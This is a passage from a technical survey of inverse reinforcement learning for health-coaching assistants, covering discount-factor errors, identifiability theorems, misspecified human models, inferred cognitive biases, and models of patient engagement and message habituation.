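If the potential Φ never exceeds M in size, the shaping formula implies that a wrong discount factor distorts a policy's value by at most M|γ₁ − γ₂|/(1 − γ₂), apart from the constant −Φ(s₀). In the three-state task, which has only one intermediate state, this bound is M|γ₁ − γ₂|. With M = 10 and an assumed factor of 0.89, it is 0.1, too little to make quitting look better than exercising. With such a limit on Φ, a small error does little harm, but the bound grows as the person becomes more patient, because 1/(1 − γ₂) rises from 10 at a discount factor of 0.9 to 100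 at 0.99.

Economists usually impose a stricter condition. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes fixing the reward of one reference action in each state, for example by giving an outside option an immediate reward of zero. In the therapy task, suppose a therapist correctly sets the reward for quitting at 0 and the benefit of finishing at 2. An assistant that assumes a discount factor of 0.8 then infers a burden of 0.8, and one that assumes 0.89 infers 0.98. The true burden is 1, so the error in the inferred burden shrinks as the error in the discount factor does.

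This depends on the therapist being right. If the therapist sets the benefit at 4, even an assistant with the correct discount factor infers a burden of 2.8, and its model still fits the patient's behaviour perfectly. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls the assumption "far from innocuous" for this reason. Even setting the reward for skipping a session at zero may be wrong, because some patients feel relief when they skip and others feel guilty.

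The chainworld's search ranges also act as a prior. They exclude patients who enjoy the sessions or dislike reaching the goal, but they still allow some pairs of patients who behave alike and need different help.

### Being wrong consistently

If an assistant infers a reward with the wrong discount factor and then plans with that same factor, the two errors largely cancel as long as the task stays the same. When discounted at 0.8, all three rewards in the earlier table give exercising a value of exactly 0.8, which is the patient's own figure.

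The argument extends to longer tasks. The behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational person with a known β reveals how much worse each action is than the best one in the same state, and every reward that fits the behaviour reproduces those differences. A policy's shortfall from the best policy is the discounted sum of the differences along its path, so a wrong discount factor only changes how much later differences count. This is consistent with the theorems because they evaluate the true and inferred rewards at the same discount factor, whereas here each reward is evaluated at its own.

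However, an assistant that relies on this can do little more than recommend what the person already does most often. It also can't use the good fit as evidence that its discount factor is right. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), for any policy that gives every action a positive probability, there is a reward that accounts for it, at least under the maximum-entropy model.

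Useful help usually changes the person's transitions or discount factor. Software that takes over part of a task changes where the person's actions lead, and exercises in imagining the future are meant to change the discount factor. The assistant then needs an inferred reward that stays correct after the change. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that behaviour observed in one setting cannot guarantee this, even if the assistant's model of the person is exactly right.

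This can matter even when the potentials aren't large. For example, patients C and D in the three-state task both have a discount factor of 0.5. Patient C has a burden of 1 and a benefit of 1.6, while patient D's burden and benefit are both 0.4. Their rewards differ by shaping with a potential of only 1.2.

| Value of exercising | Patient C | Patient D |
|---|---|---|
| Without help | −0.2 | −0.2 |
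| Discount factor raised to 0.8 | 0.28 | −0.08 |
| Burden lowered by 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Both patients are plausible, so a prior would probably not separate them. Confusing them does harm if the assistant raises the discount factor but not if it lowers the burden, as with patients A and B in the chainworld. Lowering the burden adds the same amount to both rewards, so they still differ only by shaping. This requires the assistant to have the person's discount factor right. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports more generally that some important classes of prediction about new conditions are reliable even when the reward is ambiguous.

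### What is best for someone who changes their mind

An assistant helping a hyperbolic discounter first has to decide what "best" means. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, use the example of a gym membership for a person with k = 1. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the result 30. Beforehand, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home. With these same rewards, a precommitted person buys the membership and exercises, a naive one buys it and goes home, and a sophisticated one never buys it.

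An assistant might want to recommend what the person would do if they discounted exponentially, since they would not then change their mind. Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour alone generally cannot identify this policy. For every reward, there is another that leads to the same behaviour in the hyperbolic discounter but has different optimal policies at the chosen exponential factor. This holds for noisy versions of all three types and in nearly every task that is certain to end. For example, if patients C and D discounted hyperbolically with k = 1, they would still behave alike, because they would also halve the value of a reward one step away. But at an exponential factor of 0.8, exercising is best for C and quitting is best for D.

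The theorem excludes the case where the exponential factor equals the weight the person gives to a reward one step away. For a hyperbolic discounter, this weight is 1/(1 + k), the safe discount factor that Moore and colleagues recommend for deciding when to intervene. The exception is of limited use for reward inference, since a further theorem shows that some tasks have the same ambiguity even at this factor, because exponential and hyperbolic discounting cannot give the same weights at every delay.

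These results assume the assistant knows how the person discounts. Skalse and Abate leave the case of a wrong discount function to future work, but part of the answer already follows. The assistant infers the same reward for two people who behave identically, whatever model it uses. If their optimal policies differ, that reward must be wrong for at least one of them, though how wrong it can be is still an open question.

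### Learning rewards that transfer

Observing a person in several environments with different transitions reduces the ambiguity. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to choose these environments when demonstrations are hard to obtain. Their method first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then selects the environment expected to add the most information. They prove that the loss from using the inferred reward in any of these environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. A new environment may add a loss that more demonstrations cannot remove, because it comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveal.

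Villin and colleagues tested this on randomly generated tasks with 20 states and five actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations from a simulated expert, and methods that used several environments learned from ten. The table gives the worst loss in 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. In the "evenly diverse" sets, rewards transfer poorly between all pairs of environments, while in the "unevenly diverse" sets, some pairs are much more alike than others.

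| Method | Evenly diverse | Unevenly diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Infer a reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copy the behaviour from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Infer a reward, cycling through all ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Infer a reward, choosing actively from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |

A reward inferred from one environment did worse in new environments than copying the expert's behaviour. Nobody had designed these rewards to mislead, so the result weakens the argument that the theorems describe only contrived cases. However, the rewards could take a separate value for each state and action, so the experiment does not show how well an assistant with a restrictive prior would do.

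It also tests ambiguity without any error in the assumed parameters. The learner knows the transitions in every environment, and the expert weights all rewards within a fixed number of steps equally, so there is no discount factor to estimate. But Villin and colleagues extend their theory to experts whose choices are more or less noisy than assumed, which adds an error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the optimal policy.

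In a separate test with mazes, the method often chose mazes where the expert could not reach any goal. If the expert wanders evenly through the open squares, the learner can infer that none of them is worth more than the others. A coaching assistant could do something similar by offering an optional session that does not count towards the patient's progress. The patient's decision to take part would depend only on how pleasant or unpleasant the session is, so the assistant could learn about the burden of a session without assuming a discount factor.

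## How far errors in a model of behaviour carry over into the inferred reward

While the theorems of Skalse and Abate concern errors in an assumed parameter, such as the discount factor, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study errors in predicted behaviour in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They show that in contrived cases an assistant can predict a person's choices almost correctly and still infer a reward that is far from correct. Under two assumptions, however, the reward error stays in proportion to the prediction error.

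### Measuring the error in predicted behaviour

Hong and colleagues describe a reward with parameters θ, such as the value a patient places on recovery. The assistant chooses the θ that makes the recorded behaviour most likely under its model of the person. The reward error is the squared distance between this estimate and the true θ.

They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the person's actual choice probabilities p with the model's predictions q:

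KL = Σ p(action) × ln[p(action) / q(action)]

The divergence is zero when the model matches the person's behaviour. If a patient exercises on 60% of days, the divergence is 0.023 when the model predicts 70% and 0.311 when it predicts 90%. The divergence is infinite if the model assigns zero probability to something the person does.

The worst-case divergence is the largest value across all states and all rewards the person might have. The weighted divergence uses only the person's true reward and averages over states according to how often the person visits them. A model that is wrong only about nearly recovered patients therefore has a small weighted divergence for a patient who rarely reaches that stage.

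### A tiny bias that ruins the inference

The inferred reward can be badly wrong even when the worst-case divergence is small. Hong and colleagues prove that for any task with continuous actions, any record of behaviour and any human model, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The recorded actions are the ones this person is most likely to take, so the error is not due to unlucky data.

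Their example has a single action between 0 and 1, which could be the intensity setting on an exercise machine. Patients with θ near 1 prefer hard sessions and those with θ near 0 prefer gentle ones. The assistant sees one session near full intensity and infers a θ near 1. But suppose patients who prefer gentle sessions are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a setting within a tiny range around the recorded one. If this range is a trillionth of the dial, they choose a setting in it less than once in a thousand sessions, and the divergence stays below 0.02. Yet a session at the recorded setting is much more likely to come from one of them, so the correct inference is a θ near 0.

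Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, because the bias has to affect exactly the recorded actions and not almost identical ones. The theorem also doesn't cover a patient who can only exercise or skip.

### When the reward error stays in proportion

The positive result is a bound on the reward error, averaged over the records the person might produce:

average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × weighted divergence

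The constant c describes how sharply the likelihood of the person's behaviour falls as θ moves away from its best-fitting value.

The bound assumes that a single θ fits the person's behaviour best, so it does not contradict Skalse and Abate's theorems, which rely on different rewards fitting the same behaviour equally well. For a real patient, this assumption holds only if the designer has already settled every aspect of the reward that behaviour cannot reveal.

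The other assumption is strong log-concavity. The logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, must bend downwards everywhere by at least c. An action that becomes less likely as a reward rises therefore cannot become more likely again as the reward rises further. A patient could break this rule by resting today if they care little about recovery, exercising if they care moderately, and resting if they care a great deal, to save their strength for tomorrow's appointment. A rest day then fits two very different rewards. Hong and colleagues give a similar counterexample, a small grid where going up is best when θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between.

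With plenty of data, the bound follows from a short argument. A model's surprise at an observed action is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives that action. The assistant chooses the θ with the lowest average surprise. Because of the curvature, the average surprise at the true θ exceeds this minimum by at least c/2 times the squared reward error. No model can have a lower average surprise than one that predicts the person's exact probabilities, and the divergence is the difference in average surprise between that model and the assistant's model at the true θ. So c/2 times the squared error cannot exceed the divergence. The paper's proof drops a term that can be negative, a problem this more direct argument avoids.

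Suppose a patient values exercising 0.41 more than skipping and is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, so they exercise on 60% of days. The assistant models the patient with the same rule but wrongly believes that the patient's family also rewards each session with praise. The more praise it assumes, the more exercise it predicts at the true θ, so the less of the observed exercise it attributes to the patient's own preference.

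| Predicted exercise days | Divergence | Inferred θ | Error in θ | Largest error the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.005 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.023 | −0.04 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 0.311 | −1.39 | 1.79 | 2.63 |

The bound on the squared error is linear in the divergence, so the largest error it allows grows with the square root of the divergence. Reducing the divergence to a quarter only halves that error.

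The bound is also weaker for people who behave very consistently, because their choices reveal little about how strongly they prefer what they choose. For a Boltzmann-rational patient with β = 1 who exercises with probability p, the curvature is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for someone who exercises on half of all days and about 0.01 for someone who exercises on 99% of them. The same divergence therefore allows a squared error about 25 times as large for the second person.

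Hong and colleagues also derive limits on the divergence for two specific mistakes. If the person discounts by γ* and the model assumes γ, the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ − γ*| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ*))

If the model is instead wrong about the transition probabilities the person believes, the limit has the same form, except that the error in those probabilities replaces |γ − γ*| and the denominator contains (1 − γ)². Both limits approach zero as the error does, but they are too loose to use as tolerances. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors near 0.9, guaranteeing a divergence below 0.02 would require the discount factor to be right to within 0.00005.

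A small error in the inferred reward can still lead to poor help, because in some new environments it causes a large loss. Hong and colleagues therefore bound only the error in the reward itself.

### Simulated biases and human players

Hong and colleagues tested how errors in a model of behaviour affect the inferred reward, using three 8-by-4 grids. The simulated person has to avoid lava and can either head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Three moves in ten go in an unintended direction. The assistant knows everything except the goal's value, which it estimates on a scale from 1 to 4.

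One imposed bias was an illusion of control, in which the person believes that unintended moves are rarer than they are. This person takes the dangerous route to the goal even when the waypoint is close and safe, so an assistant that assumes the person's beliefs are correct may overestimate the goal's value.

The other bias was a discount factor below the true 0.98. Suppose the goal is six steps further away than the waypoint, and ignore the lava and the unintended moves. A person with a discount factor of 0.8 values the goal at 3 × 0.8⁶ = 0.79 and the waypoint at 1, so they stop at the waypoint. An assistant that assumes a discount factor of 0.98 must infer that the goal is worth less than 1.13, rather than 3.

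Hong and colleagues increased each bias in steps from zero. The reward error grew with the weighted divergence, but less than proportionally, and small divergences never led to large reward errors. A mistaken belief about unintended moves distorted the inferred reward most in the grid where it changed behaviour most. The divergence was therefore a better guide to the reward error than the size of the mistaken belief was.

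They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft on a pad. Here the unknown θ was the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the thrusters push sideways, and others were still learning the game. Each inference used 10,000 observations.

For the test with human data, ten people played a version with simpler controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human. They then mixed the program's behaviour with near-optimal play to create a series of increasingly accurate human models. The error in the inferred reward fell as the share of imitated human behaviour rose.

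These results are encouraging but fairly weak evidence about real assistants. The models improved by moving straight towards the correct answer, which a designer could arrange only if they already knew that answer. Every experiment also had only one unknown number, so the ambiguities that make reward inference fragile had little chance to arise.

### A short-sighted person who reveals more

Biases can make a person's wishes easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with several kinds of bias, including short-sightedness, optimism, loss aversion and random choice. When the learner knew the exact bias, biased behaviour revealed more about the reward than rational behaviour did, for at least one strength of every bias except the one based on loss aversion.

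A rational person may do the same thing under many different rewards. If exercising is the better choice whether recovery is worth 5 or 50, a rational patient always exercises, and the record is the same for both values. A Boltzmann-rational patient skips more often when the value is lower, so how often they skip gives evidence about the value.

In a driving simulation, Chan and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the driver planned, and a learner inferred which of four possible rewards the driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four rewards, so the probability the learner gave to the true one typically stayed at 0.25, no better than a guess. When drivers planned only three steps ahead, that probability rose to 0.50, because those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake.

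The benefit depends on knowing the bias. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a short-sighted person in a grid takes a small nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. In a therapy version, a patient chooses between a massage, which brings relief worth 1 in three days, and exercises, which bring a recovery worth 4 in six days. The patient plans only four days ahead, so they choose the massage without considering the recovery.

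Suppose the assistant assumes that the patient is Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, the value Chan and colleagues used, and ignores discounting over these few days. Under the true reward, it gives the choice of massage a probability of about exp(−10 × 3), which is less than one in a trillion. After seeing this choice once, the assistant therefore almost rules out that reward and concludes that the patient values recovery about as much as the massage or less. An assistant that knows the four-day horizon learns only that the massage has some value, and keeps its prior belief about recovery.

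This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' bound, because the divergence here is also large, at about 30. With β = 1, the model would give the choice a probability of 0.05 and the divergence would be 3, so a less confident model does less damage.

In Chan and colleagues' simulations, an assistant that treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational could estimate their reward less accurately than one that ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. The assistant often did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias, even if it got the strength wrong. It also did better when it assumed people were short-sighted, even if it confused a limited horizon with a low discount factor. In the therapy example, any assumed horizon from three to five days leads to the same correct inference.

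Similar mistakes arise when a person overlooks an option. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because they never notice the cheaper packet. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both infers a liking for flashy packaging and high prices. In simulations, such errors usually left the robot's best policy unchanged, but some were very harmful, and at the extreme the robot could infer the opposite of what the person wanted. The worst cases arose when the robot wrongly believed the best option was available to the person and was also unaware of some options the person did have.

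### Inferring what people believe about the controls

An assistant can try to infer a person's bias instead of assuming one. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) did this for people's mistaken beliefs about what their actions do, assuming that people act almost optimally given those beliefs. For example, someone who keeps pressing "left" when their target is below them may think that the button moves them down.

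The method uses tasks whose goals the assistant knows to find the transition probabilities that, if the person believed them, would make their recorded actions most likely. For each task, the value of every action must satisfy a Bellman equation that uses these believed probabilities instead of the real ones. The assistant can then use the inferred beliefs in tasks whose goals it doesn't know.

With only one known task, the method could fit any behaviour with a model in which the person expects every button to lead straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different targets. They also test a restriction under which the person may confuse the buttons but cannot expect a result that no button produces.

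In a simulated 7-by-7 grid with scrambled buttons, the inferred beliefs became more accurate as the number of known tasks grew. The restriction helped when the buttons were scrambled the same way everywhere, but had mixed effects when the scrambling varied from place to place. In another simulation, the user steered a moving object as if inertia did not exist, and the method correctly inferred that belief.

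Reddy and colleagues then found that a standard reward-inference method failed to learn the simulated user's reward when it assumed the user's beliefs were correct, but succeeded when given the inferred beliefs. Estimating beliefs and rewards together worked much less well, though better than chance. The known tasks are therefore important to the method, and a designer has to find situations where the person's goal is not in doubt.

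The user study had twelve participants with an average age of 24, who played Lunar Lander with nine possible landing sites. After a short practice, each played 45 episodes with assistance and 45 without, in an order that varied between participants. The assistant did not know the landing site. Each time the player pressed a key, the assistant inferred where the player expected the spacecraft to go next, then fired whichever thruster would come closest to that result in the real game.

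Unassisted players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. A slower version of the game explained their actions better than the real one. With assistance, they landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). The table shows some of the other results, with ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Different actions per minute | 18 | 84 |
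| "My intended actions were carried out" | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| "I landed between the flags" | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| "I enjoyed playing the game" | 3.92 | 5.92 |

The results show that the inferred model was useful, but not that it described what players believed, because slow reactions could also make someone play as if the game were slower. The assistance reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, and Reddy and colleagues did not compare it with an assistant that only slowed the game down.

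The study also did not test personalisation. Each participant's assistant used a model fitted to earlier participants' play, and a model fitted afterwards to the participant's own play was the same, so the assistant was correcting a mistake that players had in common. Reddy and colleagues also assume that beliefs stay fixed, which suits someone who has practised but still finds the controls awkward better than it suits a beginner.

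### Inferring a bias while giving advice

An assistant may have to help without first learning from known tasks. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, the assistant gives advice from the start while estimating the user's reward and biases together. It keeps a weighted set of possible users, each with a reward and a bias, and after each action the user takes, it gives more weight to those likely to have acted that way. When planning its advice, it also considers how much it would learn from the user's response.

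In one simulated task, an assistant helps users choose sights for a day trip from 100 options. About half the users have an anchoring bias and refuse to add anything more than 500 metres from their current route. An assistant that assumes nobody has this bias may interpret a refusal as a lack of interest in the sight. Over 75 runs, the assistant that inferred whether each user had the bias produced better trips after 11 interactions than versions that assumed everyone or nobody had it.

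The other task is to manage stocks of three products when demand is uncertain. The simulated users consistently overestimate or underestimate demand. Over 20 runs, they earned an average reward of 123.7 alone and 185.5 with advice. An assistant that watched the user for a while and then took over earned 165.6, and one that took over with full knowledge of the user's reward earned 187.6. Here too, inferring the bias worked better than assuming a fixed one.

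The advising assistant outperformed automation only partly because it inferred the reward better. In the trip task, its estimates were only slightly more accurate than those of the automated alternatives. The more important reason was that users could reject bad advice, whereas a bad automatic decision took effect directly. This protection fails when a bias leads people to accept bad advice. The simulated users also chose exactly as the assistant's model assumed, with only their reward and bias unknown, so the experiments do not test a bias that the designer failed to anticipate.

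### Attention, learning and planning depth

The studies above date from 2018 to 2022, and work from 2025 and 2026 has extended the approach to other biases. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated drivers who plan well but overlook some of the objects on the road. They fitted a standard model, with adjustable noise, discounting and a bonus for driving on ice, to a driver who ignored ice. The best-fitting model drove too erratically and sometimes missed the destination. A designer could at least notice such a poor fit, whereas a more flexible reward function could hide the problem by fitting the behaviour perfectly.

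When Banerjee and colleagues instead fitted the attentional biases directly, they recovered a tendency to ignore ice or traffic cones, but were less successful with parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that drivers tend to pay attention to parked cars whatever their bias, so the bias has little effect on what they do. In more realistic road scenes, 12 minutes of driving was enough to estimate three biases. The drivers were again simulated, and the method was given their rewards.

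*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a person is still learning what they like, what an assistant can infer about their rewards depends on what it can assume about how they learn. If it knows only that the person's average regret shrinks to zero, it can identify good actions by copying the person's most recent choice, but no method can reliably recover the sizes of the rewards, which a coaching assistant also needs. If the person is Boltzmann-rational and their estimates of the rewards converge on the truth, the assistant can recover the sizes from how often the person chooses each action, provided it fixes the overall level of the rewards.

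Villin and colleagues derive a more favourable limit for errors in β than the general limit of Hong and colleagues. Villin and colleagues' limit on the resulting loss grows with the square of the relative error, so it is one twenty-fifth as large for a 10% error as for a 50% error.

The most direct evidence from real people comes from Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*. They analysed 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. They compared a standard method, in which everyone plans over the whole task, with a new one in which planning depth varies with the situation. The new method predicted people's actions better in episodes that were not used to fit either method.

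| | Road crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Actions predicted correctly, standard method | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Actions predicted correctly, variable depth | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Correlation between the two methods' rewards | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Correlation between repeated runs of one method | 0.80–0.85 | 0.83–0.88 |

The two methods' rewards were almost as similar as the rewards from two runs of the same method, so in these tasks a considerably better model of behaviour changed the inferred reward only a little. This looks very different from the result for Chan and colleagues' short-sighted person, but these planners still took distant rewards into account. Each added up rewards explicitly for a limited number of steps and used a learned estimate for everything beyond.

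Nobody knows what the participants' true rewards were, so agreement between the methods does not show that either reward is correct. Prediction accuracy does not show this either, because a program that only imitated the participants, without inferring any reward, predicted 68.9% of actions in the crossing task and 79.4% on the highway, more than either method.

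## Planning for adherence that rises and falls with the advice given

An assistant's advice can change how a person responds to its later advice. People can habituate to repeated messages, which the chainworld tests left out. A pause can restore some of a message's effect. Being asked too often can also put people off the whole programme. A patient who follows advice to do a hard session may be too tired for the next one, or may start a habit that makes the next one easier.

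Researchers in mobile health often call the strain of frequent messages burden too. Unlike burden in the chainworld, it carries over into later days.

A patient's responses can change while the parameters that govern them stay the same. Suppose each message halves the chance that a patient responds to the next one, and each day without a message restores half of what was lost. The chance rises and falls, but the two rules stay fixed, so an assistant that knows them can plan its messages around them. If, after a few months, each message starts to cut the chance by three quarters, the rules have changed, which is drift. The response rate falls in both cases, but a pause is enough in the first, while in the second the assistant has to relearn how the patient reacts.

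### Engagement from one day to the next

Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, model patients who use an app that recommends one of several treatments each day, or none. A single number, engagement, describes the patient's current capacity to take part. It follows the rule

xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + b·uₜ + c·dₜ + wₜ

Here xₜ is engagement on day t, uₜ is 1 if the app makes a recommendation, dₜ is 1 if the patient follows it, and wₜ is random noise. The parameter a, between 0 and 1, is the share of engagement that carries over to the next day. Each treatment has its own b, the effect of receiving the recommendation, and c, the effect of following it. Either can be positive or negative.

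The chance that the patient follows a recommendation is

1 / (1 + exp(−(xₜ + μ)))

where μ describes how readily the patient accepts that treatment. The chance is 0.5 when xₜ + μ is 0, 0.73 when it is 1 and 0.27 when it is −1.

Suppose a is 0.5 and the app can recommend a full exercise session worth 1 or a light stretch worth 0.6. Recommending the full session lowers the next day's engagement by 1.5, recommending the stretch has no effect, and following either recommendation raises engagement by 0.4. If μ is 0 for both and engagement is 1 today, the patient would follow either recommendation with probability 0.73. The table ignores noise and assumes that the app recommends the full session tomorrow.

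| Recommendation today | Expected reward today | Engagement tomorrow if followed | If ignored | Chance of following tomorrow | Expected reward over both days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full session | 0.73 | −0.6 | −1.0 | 0.33 | 1.06 |
| Light stretch | 0.44 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.13 |

An assistant that considers only today's reward recommends the full session every day, because the patient is equally likely to follow either recommendation and the session is worth more. Engagement then settles near −3, where the patient follows about one recommendation in twenty. Recommending a stretch every day would keep engagement near 0.5 and yield a reward of about 0.37 a day instead of 0.05. The assistant could make this mistake even if it predicted each day's adherence perfectly, because it ignores how today's recommendation affects tomorrow's engagement.

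The estimate of that effect doesn't have to be exact. In the two-day problem, the assistant makes the right first recommendation as long as its estimate of b for the full session is below about −1.22, so it can underestimate the strain by almost a fifth without harm.

### Learning the parameters while giving advice

The assistant can estimate a, b and c by ordinary least squares, predicting each day's engagement from the previous day's engagement, recommendation and response. In the example, engagement falls from 1 to −1.0 when the patient ignores the full session and to −0.6 when they follow it, so c is the difference, 0.4. Pulick and colleagues estimate μ by maximum likelihood. If a patient with an engagement of 1 follows a recommendation half the time, μ is −1.

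If someone followed every recommendation, only the sum of b and c could be estimated, because the two effects would always occur together. This can't happen in the model because engagement stays within fixed limits, so the chance of following a recommendation never reaches 0 or 1.

Pulick and colleagues prove that if the app makes a fixed share of its choices at random, the estimation errors shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√T over T days, so halving them takes about four times as much data. Permanent random choices suit a clinical trial, but in treatment they would keep producing poor recommendations long after the app had learned enough to avoid them.

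Their algorithm for treatment, UCB-BOLD, explores only where it might still find something better. It divides the programme into periods and, at the start of each, re-estimates the parameters and adds a bonus to the reward of each recommendation. The bonus is larger when the app is less certain about the recommendation's effects, so it shrinks as the recommendation is used. The algorithm then computes the best long-term policy with these increased rewards and follows it until enough new data have come in.

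UCB-BOLD's regret grows roughly with √T, so its average regret per day falls towards zero. But the guarantee is of little use for a programme of ordinary length, because the bound also grows with 1/(1 − γ)³, where γ is the assistant's discount factor. That factor is 125 at γ = 0.8 and 125,000 at γ = 0.98. Pulick and colleagues found the theoretical bonuses too large for practical use and scaled them down in their experiments, so the proof does not strictly cover the version they tested.

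The measure of regret is also lenient because each day it compares the app's current policy with the best policy starting from the patient's current engagement, however low. If the app exhausts a patient and then switches to the best policy, regret stops accumulating, even while the patient is still recovering.

### Two years with synthetic patients

Pulick and colleagues used a trial with 16 office workers, lasting up to four working weeks, to create realistic parameters. Every hour, the trial randomly assigned each worker a prompt to stand up, a prompt to take a short walk, or no message. In the fitted model, prompts tended to lower engagement, the walking prompt more than the standing one, while following a prompt tended to raise it. All of these effects were considerably uncertain.

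Pulick and colleagues drew 100 synthetic patients from the fitted distribution and simulated each one 25 times for up to 730 days. They added a motivational message, which the trial had not included. The message earns no reward and causes no strain, but it can raise engagement when the patient follows it.

They compared UCB-BOLD with simple fixed policies, two versions of Q-learning, and a myopic bandit. A bandit algorithm learns which option has the highest immediate reward and usually ignores how its choice affects later rewards. The table gives the average regret over 730 days among the patients whom each method served worst, as a fraction of the regret from random recommendations.

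| Method | Worst half | Worst quarter | Worst tenth | Worst twentieth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB-BOLD | 0.130 | 0.168 | 0.229 | 0.298 |
| Better version of Q-learning | 0.369 | 0.463 | 0.565 | 0.656 |
| Myopic bandit | 0.395 | 0.576 | 0.742 | 0.870 |

UCB-BOLD's regret in these groups is between a third and a half of the next-best method's. The ranking was much the same in 180-day runs, except that Q-learning was further behind because it needs more data.

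The myopic bandit is in effect a test of one misspecification, because it ignores how advice affects the patient's engagement the next day. It does observe current engagement and learns how engagement affects adherence. The omission did little harm for roughly 30–40% of patients, for whom fixed or myopic policies were close to optimal because a single recommendation was best at almost every level of engagement. When the walking prompt was worth most and the motivational message had no effect, the myopic bandit had a lower median regret than UCB-BOLD, though it did much worse for some patients.

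Planning helped more when the motivational message was stronger, when low engagement carried a penalty, and when the assistant gave more weight to the future. Part of UCB-BOLD's advantage therefore depends on the message's effect, which nobody had measured.

The experiments do not show what happens when the engagement equation itself is wrong. The synthetic patients follow it, their parameters stay fixed for two years, and the app observes their engagement exactly. In the office trial nobody had measured engagement, so the fitting procedure had to infer it. Pulick and colleagues say they did not use the trial to compare their model's structure with alternatives.

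The model also assumes that engagement returns to zero when the app stays silent. Suppose a patient's engagement really settles at −0.5. With a at 0.5, it loses an extra 0.25 every day. An app that makes a recommendation almost every day will attribute most of this loss to its recommendations and overestimate their harm.

Another weakness is that the trial measured effects from hour to hour, but the simulations use the same parameters from day to day. If a prompt's effect halves every hour, only 0.4% remains after eight hours, so a daily assistant would have little remaining effect to plan for. Pulick and colleagues acknowledge that effects may fade more slowly or more quickly in a daily programme.

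### When each kind of message wears out separately

An earlier model tracks messages instead of the patient's overall engagement. Mintz, Aswani and colleagues (2017), in *Non-Stationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, give each kind of message a state that falls when the assistant sends it and recovers when it does not. In one of their simulations, the state lies between 0 and 1 and follows this rule:

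state tomorrow = 0.6 × state today + 0.5 − (1 if sent today)

Sending a message when its freshness is 1 lowers its freshness to 0.1 and its chance of success from 0.69 to 0.56. If the message is not sent for three days, its freshness returns to 1. The assistant is given this rule but has to learn each message's starting freshness and the part of its appeal that does not wear out.

Their algorithm, ROGUE-UCB, estimates these quantities and picks the message with the highest plausible reward in its current state. Under suitable conditions, its regret grows with the logarithm of time, which is slower than √T. However, it is given in advance how fast people habituate and recover, whereas UCB-BOLD has to learn the corresponding parameters.

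Mintz and colleagues tested a tuned version of ROGUE-UCB, without the formal guarantee, on simulated patients based on a five-month weight-loss trial. The trial's app sent five kinds of messages, including ones about knowledge, motivation and social support. Over 1,000 simulated days, the patients took about 1,000 more steps a day with tuned ROGUE-UCB than with the next-best method.

A method that learned only from a window of recent results did no better than choosing messages at random. Discarding old data to keep up with change assumes that the change is independent of what the assistant does. In this simulation, a message's recent results were often poor because the assistant had just been sending it.

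The simulated patients again follow the algorithm's own model. The app always sends one of the five messages, so it can deal with habituation by rotating them, but that would not work for a patient who is tired of notifications in general. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Multi-Agent Combinatorial Bandits with Nonstationary Rewards* (Adams, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) applies similar rules to deciding which patients a limited number of health workers should visit. In simulations based on a diabetes programme in India, its method improved enrolment up to three times as much as the baselines did.

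### HeartSteps and the dose of recent messages

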